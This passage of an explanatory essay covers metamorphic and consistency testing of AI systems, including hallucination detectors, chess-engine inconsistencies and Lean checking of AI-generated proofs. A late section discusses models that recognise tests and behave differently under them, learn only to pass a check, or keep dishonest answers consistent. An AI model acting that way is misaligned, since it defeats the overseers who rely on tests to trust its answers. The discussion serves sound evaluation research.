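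### What developers can do about a violation

When ordinary software fails a test, a programmer can trace the failure to a piece of code and correct it. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) points out that the cause of a language model's mistake may lie in billions of parameters, trained on data that the developer never saw. Many developers also use another company's model and cannot change it. They can reword the prompt, filter the outputs or add *guardrails*, which are separate checks that block unwanted inputs or outputs. Developers who control the model can fine-tune it, but this can introduce new mistakes, just as retraining any other network can.

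Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations and rerunning them whenever the model, the prompt or the way people use the system changes. Developers can then watch for changes in the failure rate without having to explain every violation. False alarms matter less in this comparison because a bad paraphrase will usually cause a violation both before and after the change.

The failure rate can still mislead. If a new prompt makes the answers longer, their similarity scores may fall even if the answers are no worse. A model that replied "unknown" to every question would satisfy every relation that requires equivalent answers.

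### Two uses with known answers

Developers can also run a metamorphic check while a system is in use and hold back any answer that fails. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the check's *precision*, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and its *recall*, the share of wrong answers that it flags. Researchers have measured both on questions with known answers.

*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun et al., 2025) describes MetaQA, a tool that looks for false statements of fact. If a model answers that baseball is the most popular sport in Japan, MetaQA has it write several restatements and several negations of this answer, then asks it separately whether each one is true. If the answer is right, the model should accept every restatement and reject every negation. Each rejected restatement or accepted negation scores 1, each "not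 sure" scores 0.5, and MetaQA flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5. With five restatements and five negations, a model that rejects two restatements, accepts three negations and is unsure about one other statement averages 0.55, so MetaQA flags its answer.

Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, checked programs GPT-4 had written for the 164 problems in HumanEval. They had GPT-4 paraphrase each problem and write a program for every paraphrase, then ran all the programs on the same inputs, up to 20 per problem. They flagged the original program if more than half of the others disagreed with it on at least one input. They also tried repeating the unchanged prompt.

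| What the check looks for | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers from GPT-4o | Restatements and negations | 69.9% | 50.4% |
| False answers from GPT-4o | Same question repeated | 62.5% | 30.6% |
| Wrong programs from GPT-4 | Paraphrased problems | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| Wrong programs from GPT-4 | Same problem repeated | 56.5% | 58.3% |

These checks are much better than flagging answers at random, which would have had a precision of 17% to 28%, depending on the dataset, because that was the share of GPT-4o's answers that were false. But MetaQA still missed half of the false answers. Zheng and colleagues explain that such checks miss a falsehood if the model repeats it in every wording.

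The results for programs are based on small numbers. GPT-4 wrote 24 wrong programs, and the check flagged 18 of them along with 12 correct ones. Paraphrasing found only about four more wrong programs than repeating the prompt did. For most of the wrong programs the check missed, the paraphrases were almost identical to the original problem, so GPT-4 made the same mistake each time.

A paraphrase can change the problem, which caused one false alarm. The original problem was to write a function that removes all elements occurring more than once, which turns the list 1, 2, 2, 3 into 1, 3. The paraphrases used the phrase "eliminate duplicates", which most programmers would take to mean 1, 2, 3. The program written for the original wording was correct, but it was flagged as wrong because its output differed from the majority's.

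A stricter rule, which flagged a program if any other program disagreed with it, raised recall to 83.3% but lowered precision to 36.7%. As with image classifiers, false alarms would make up a larger share of the flagged programs if the model were wrong less often. If only 6 of the 164 programs were wrong, and the rates of detection and false alarm stayed the same, the original check would flag about 18 programs, and 13 or 14 of them would be correct. A better model would probably also misread fewer paraphrases, which would reduce the false alarms, but it wouldn't help with paraphrases that actually describe a different task.

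## Do the checks carry over to models that outperform people?

MetaQA was tested on questions with known answers, so the false answers it missed could be counted. If a model is better than every person at some task, nobody can supply the right answers, and an expert who disagrees with the model is probably wrong. Fluri and colleagues propose testing such a model with relations that people can still verify. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the second figure is lower, at least one of the two is wrong, whatever Argentina's real chances are.

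### A chess engine that contradicts itself

Fluri and colleagues started with chess because programs already play it far better than people. Anyone can see who won a game, but people are poor judges of a superhuman engine's evaluation of a single position. But the rules make some positions equivalent, and a beginner can recognise them.

The main engine they tested was Leela Chess Zero, which rates a position after exploring possible continuations. The rating runs from −1 (the player to move will lose) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (the player will win). They checked four relations:

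- If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the rating.
- Giving White's set-up to Black and Black's to White should not change it either.
- If a player has only one legal move, the rating should be the same before and after that move.
- The rating should stay about the same after the move that Leela itself recommends.

In the last two cases, it is the opponent's turn after the move, so the tester has to reverse the sign of the second rating before comparing it with the first.

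| Relation | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.1 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing a forced move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Leela was consistent most of the time. The 0.09% in the first row is about 180 positions, but that row isn't quite comparable with the others. For that row, Fluri and colleagues applied seven transformations to each position tested and recorded the largest difference, which gave Leela more chances to fail. They also generated the positions at random, because positions without pawns are rare in master games.

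Some failures were severe. Rotating or reflecting the board changed a player's estimated winning chances by up to 69%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0% because White could now checkmate.

Small differences are harder to interpret. With perfect play, every position is a win, a draw or a loss, so a rating of 0.4 cannot be exactly right, and a rating of 0.3 for the same board turned sideways is not much worse. The check shows that the rating depends on the board's orientation, which is irrelevant, but the tester has to decide how large a difference to tolerate, as with the steering angles.

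More search made Leela more consistent, but eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. On a log-log plot, the number of failures fell almost in a straight line as the amount of search increased. If that trend continued, reducing the failures a hundredfold would take between about 160 and 6,000 times as much search.

Testing random positions is an inefficient way to find rare failures. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and keeps those that Leela rates most inconsistently. They report that it found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. Differences above 0.5 in Leela's ratings appeared in 0.2% to 0.5% of the algorithm's positions over three runs, against 0.05% of random ones. But differences above 0.05 were less common, appearing in about 9% of its positions against 15% of random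 ones. Like DeepXplore's disagreements, these figures don't measure how often failures occur in ordinary use.

Stockfish, another superhuman engine that searches differently, also violated all four relations. In tests of language models, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120% for 11% of questions. Of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail to 78 whom it would have released if their criminal records had been worse.

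### Consistent and wrong

Later researchers have extended these checks mainly to language models. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) places them within *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot judge directly. But it also cites a 2023 study that tested models on paraphrased questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong. The researchers found little or no correlation between how consistently the models answered and how often they were right.

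One explanation, given in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), is that logical checks don't detect a false belief that a model holds consistently. The wrong functions that passed all the sine relations were consistent in the same way.

*Poor-Supervised Evaluation for SuperLLM via Mutual Consistency* (2024) ranks models by how often they agree with a reference model, and offers a proof that this gives the same ranking as comparing them with the right answers. For numerical answers, the proof assumes that each model's errors are random noise with an average of zero.

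Shared errors can reverse such a ranking. Suppose the reference model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A makes the same 20 mistakes, while model B makes only 10, all on other questions. A agrees with the reference on all 100 questions and B on 70, so A ranks first although B is more accurate. If the errors had been independent, B would have ranked first, agreeing with the reference on about 74 questions, compared with about 68 for A.

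### Six conditions behind the record

Compiler testers succeeded partly because they had reliable relations and valid inputs and could perform *triage*, which means deciding which output is wrong and why. The table compares four kinds of system on six such favourable conditions.

| Condition | Compilers | Scientific codes | Language models | Models that outperform people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the relation certain? | Yes, where the language standard fixes the result | Often, within a tolerance | Seldom for free text | In chess and logic, but often not elsewhere |
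| Are the inputs valid? | A careful generator can ensure it | Usually | A paraphrase may change the meaning | Only if people can judge the change |
| Can triage settle which output is wrong? | Yes, by reading the standard | Sometimes | If people know the answer | For formal proofs, often for chess, seldom for open questions |
| Can developers repair the fault and retest? | Yes | Usually | Retraining may cause new errors | They can correct single answers more easily than the model |
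| Do compared systems err separately? | Mostly, it seems | Only in part | Much less than independence predicts | Doubtful if they learned from similar data |
| Is the system indifferent to being tested? | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | A chess engine is, but a general model may not be |

### Relations that people can vouch for

In chess, the relations are certain because they follow from rules that people wrote, and the tester doesn't have to worry about whether a paraphrase has changed the meaning. The laws of probability are just as dependable, so the World Cup example works without any knowledge of football. A superhuman model is no harder to test in this respect than a weak one.

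Most questions people would want to ask such a model have fewer relations of this kind. Suppose a model predicts which molecules will make safe drugs. A chemist changes a molecule in a way that chemists agree is harmless, and the prediction moves from "safe" to "toxic". The model may have made a mistake, or it may have learned something that chemists don't know yet. In the second case the violation is a false alarm, but nobody could tell without testing the drug. The geneticists who extended their DNA reads by 20 letters also relied on a relation that was wrong, but they could work out why afterwards.

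A forecast can also influence the event it predicts, a difficulty that Fluri and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose many people trust a model's forecasts about banks. If it gives a bank a 5% chance of failing, customers leave their money there and the bank survives. If it gives a 60% chance, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Either forecast could turn out accurate once people act on it, so two different forecasts for the same bank don't prove that the model made an error.

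### Which of two answers is wrong?

When Leela gives different ratings to two versions of the same position, the tester can let it search both for longer and see which rating the longer searches support. This is useful evidence because longer searches are more consistent, but the engine may repeat its mistake. The rook move is easier to check because the tester can play out the checkmate for anyone to see.

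Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose small core program, the *kernel*, checks every step against the axioms. This makes Lean a specified oracle. A metamorphic relation can only reject answers, but the kernel can also confirm that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, even if no person could have found the proof or could read it.

People sometimes can't check a proof by reading it. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how referees spent years on Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the tightest way to pack spheres, but could not certify it as a whole. In a more extreme case, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November 2026 that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*,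 he supplied about 17 million lines of Lean code. The organisation that develops Lean ran its checker on the code and said it had "full confidence" in the proof.

Lean could also have a bug, so programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages. Mathematicians can compare their results, which is differential testing of the oracle. The student programs showed that separately written versions can fail together. But a kernel is a small program with exact rules, which should leave less room for the kind of misunderstandings that caused the students' errors.

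### What Lean leaves unchecked

Lean's verdict applies only to what someone has written in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with a true statement and a wrong proof. The statement is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The wrong proof factorises the expression as

(x − 1)(x + 1)².

At x = 0 this equals −1, but the original expression equals 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is indeed never negative in that range. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to translate the wrong proof into Lean, it used the correct factors instead. Lean accepted the translation, so a user who saw only that result would have concluded that the original proof was right.

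Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI published the solution in September 2026, with a written proof and a Lean version. At one point the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. The researchers say the Lean code doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right, but they don't claim that the proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen believes the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

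A person also has to check that the Lean statement expresses the intended claim. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. OpenAI initially gave the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of physicists. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical blog post on a Columbia University website, reports that the committee's assessments mainly checked whether the Lean version agreed with the written claims. The post instead disputes the claim that the result solves half of the prize problem about the theory. Lean can't settle that, just as checking GNLab's code against its formula couldn't have shown that the formula was wrong.

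### OpenAI's October manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each with a Lean proof. The company's next large release, on 6 October, was only partly formalised. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given to an unreleased model. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), 127 of the 372 problems came with code that a computer could check. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the formalised share at about 42%, counting main results instead of problems. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results might contain errors.

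The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. It said an internal audit had found the problems, though Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Checking whether the three papers supported one another might well have missed the mistake, because two of them had inherited it from the first.

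Mathematicians have to triage the manuscripts without Lean proofs by reading them. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most results to be correct or correctable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Buzzard, of Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts from his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he considered seven relevant to him, and only one of those had been formally verified.

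Even experts may need several attempts to decide whether a proof is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten unpublished research problems from the First Proof challenge. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that, after consulting experts, the company first thought at least five of its proofs were likely to be correct, and later at least six. Mathematicians then found possible gaps in at least one of the six.

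Asking another model to assess a result is quicker but proves little. The mathematician who wrote Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, about the October papers, and it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". The older model may have found a real error, or it may have failed to follow a correct proof.

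When one model is much stronger than the other, a disagreement probably means the weaker one is wrong. Suppose the new model is wrong on 1% of yes-or-no questions and the older one on 20%, and that they fail independently. They will disagree on 20.6% of questions, but the new model will be wrong in only about 4% of those disagreements. When Carlini compared Claude's compiler with GCC, he could blame the new program for almost any difference. But when a new model outperforms its predecessors, the older system is the less reliable one, so most disagreements would waste the experts' time on the older system's mistakes.

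A tester can also run a metamorphic test by asking the model to prove a claim and, in a separate conversation, to disprove it. If the model does both, at least one of the arguments must be wrong. Someone still has to work out which, either by reading both or by verifying one in Lean.

### Repairing an answer, repairing a model

OpenAI could publish a corrected manuscript, but that wouldn't stop the model from making the same kind of mistake again. Developers could train the model on the pairs of questions it failed, but, as with image classifiers, passing the check afterwards wouldn't prove that its answers had improved. In chess, for example, a programmer could make Leela turn every board without pawns to a standard orientation before rating it. All eight rotated and reflected versions of a board would then receive the same rating, even if it was badly wrong. Averaging Leela's ratings for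 the eight versions would also satisfy the relation, and would probably be more accurate if the errors partly cancelled out.

To tell these two changes apart, the programmer needs evidence from outside the relation, such as the results of games against other engines. A chess engine can play thousands of games overnight, but the results of a model's advice on medicine or economic policy may take years to appear, and by then the developers will have replaced the model.

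### Where the models learned the same mistakes

Leela and Stockfish at least search in different ways, and one version of Stockfish uses evaluation rules that human experts wrote. An input that is hard for one engine is not necessarily hard for the other, but Fluri and colleagues tested each engine separately and did not measure how often both fail on the same input.

General-purpose models have more in common, since their developers train them on much the same text. The experiments with generated programs found many shared failures, even between models from different companies. Adding more such models would therefore do little to expose a mistake that came from the text they share. A metamorphic relation may not expose it either if the tester learned the subject from the same sources. Lean is valuable partly because, unlike a language model, it applies fixed rules and has learned nothing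 from examples.

### If the model recognises the test

The text of a test may reveal to a language model that it is being tested, whereas a compiler handles a test program like any other program. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* warns that a system may behave deceptively even during an evaluation that has nothing to do with deception, so test procedures need to withstand deceptive behavior.

Metamorphic tests are especially easy for a model to recognise, because they consist of nearly identical questions. If both questions appear in one conversation, the model can match its second answer to its first. Testers can prevent this by using separate conversations with no shared memory. That doesn't help if a single question looks like part of a benchmark and the model answers such questions differently from ordinary ones.

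A violation still shows that at least one answer is wrong, because two incompatible answers can't both be right, whether or not the model recognises the test. But a pass becomes much weaker evidence. Suppose a model contradicts itself on 10% of pairs in ordinary use, but recognises 80% of test pairs and never contradicts itself on those. If the recognised pairs are otherwise typical, the tester will measure a violation rate of 2%, a fifth of the rate in ordinary use.

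Testers can check whether a model behaves differently under test by giving it the same pairs of questions in two settings, one that resembles a benchmark and one that hides the questions among ordinary requests. More violations in the second setting would show that it does. This comparison also relies on a metamorphic relation, since being in a test doesn't change the right answer to a question. Finding no difference would be less informative, because the model might have recognised the test in both settings.

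Deception isn't necessary for the checks to lose their value. Developers who see a model fail a check will naturally train it to pass, and it may learn only that check. Fluri and colleagues tried a mild version of this by changing the prompt. They had GPT-4 write the opposite of each forecasting question and then answer both. The share of large violations changed as follows:

| Check | Before | After |
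|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite must add up to 100% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrases must get the same probability | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Four related probabilities must satisfy Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Each increase is only about five questions, so both could be due to chance. With the same prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo also improved on the first check and did worse on paraphrases, but it improved on Bayes' rule. The results are too mixed to suggest that a model that learns one relation will become consistent in general. Developers should therefore keep some relations out of training and use those for testing.

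Fluri and colleagues hope that consistency tests could also expose dishonest answers, assuming that a model can stay consistent more easily when it answers honestly. That seems reasonable for a weak model, whose dishonest answers would contradict each other. But a model that reasons better than the people questioning it might be able to keep its dishonest answers consistent.

### How far the analogy goes

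There is a good case for carrying the methods over. The proof that a violation involves a wrong output doesn't depend on how capable the system is. A tester only has to understand the relation, so a chess novice can catch mistakes by an engine that no grandmaster could beat. Leela's failures show that a system can surpass every person and still make mistakes that people can demonstrate. More complicated relations may also keep working as models improve, since GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo on most of the forecasting checks but only slightly better on Bayes' rule. Testers also can't compare answers with an answer key, because none exists for such questions.

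One argument against carrying the checks over is that a violation by a superhuman model may show only that the model sometimes makes mistakes, which people already knew. Compiler developers, by contrast, traced each violation to a fault, corrected it, and ran the test again. Another argument is that people can state relations only about the parts of a subject they understand, but they want the model's help with the rest. If the model is wrong there in a consistent way, it may pass every check.

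This objection is most serious for open research questions, where a violation can leave the tester with two impressive arguments and no way to choose between them. It is much weaker in chess and formal mathematics, where people can find the wrong answer and confirm a correction. Mathematicians can make a research claim checkable in this way by formalising it in Lean, as long as someone checks that the Lean statement matches what they meant. On the day of its October release, OpenAI had done the formalising for about a third of its 372 problems.
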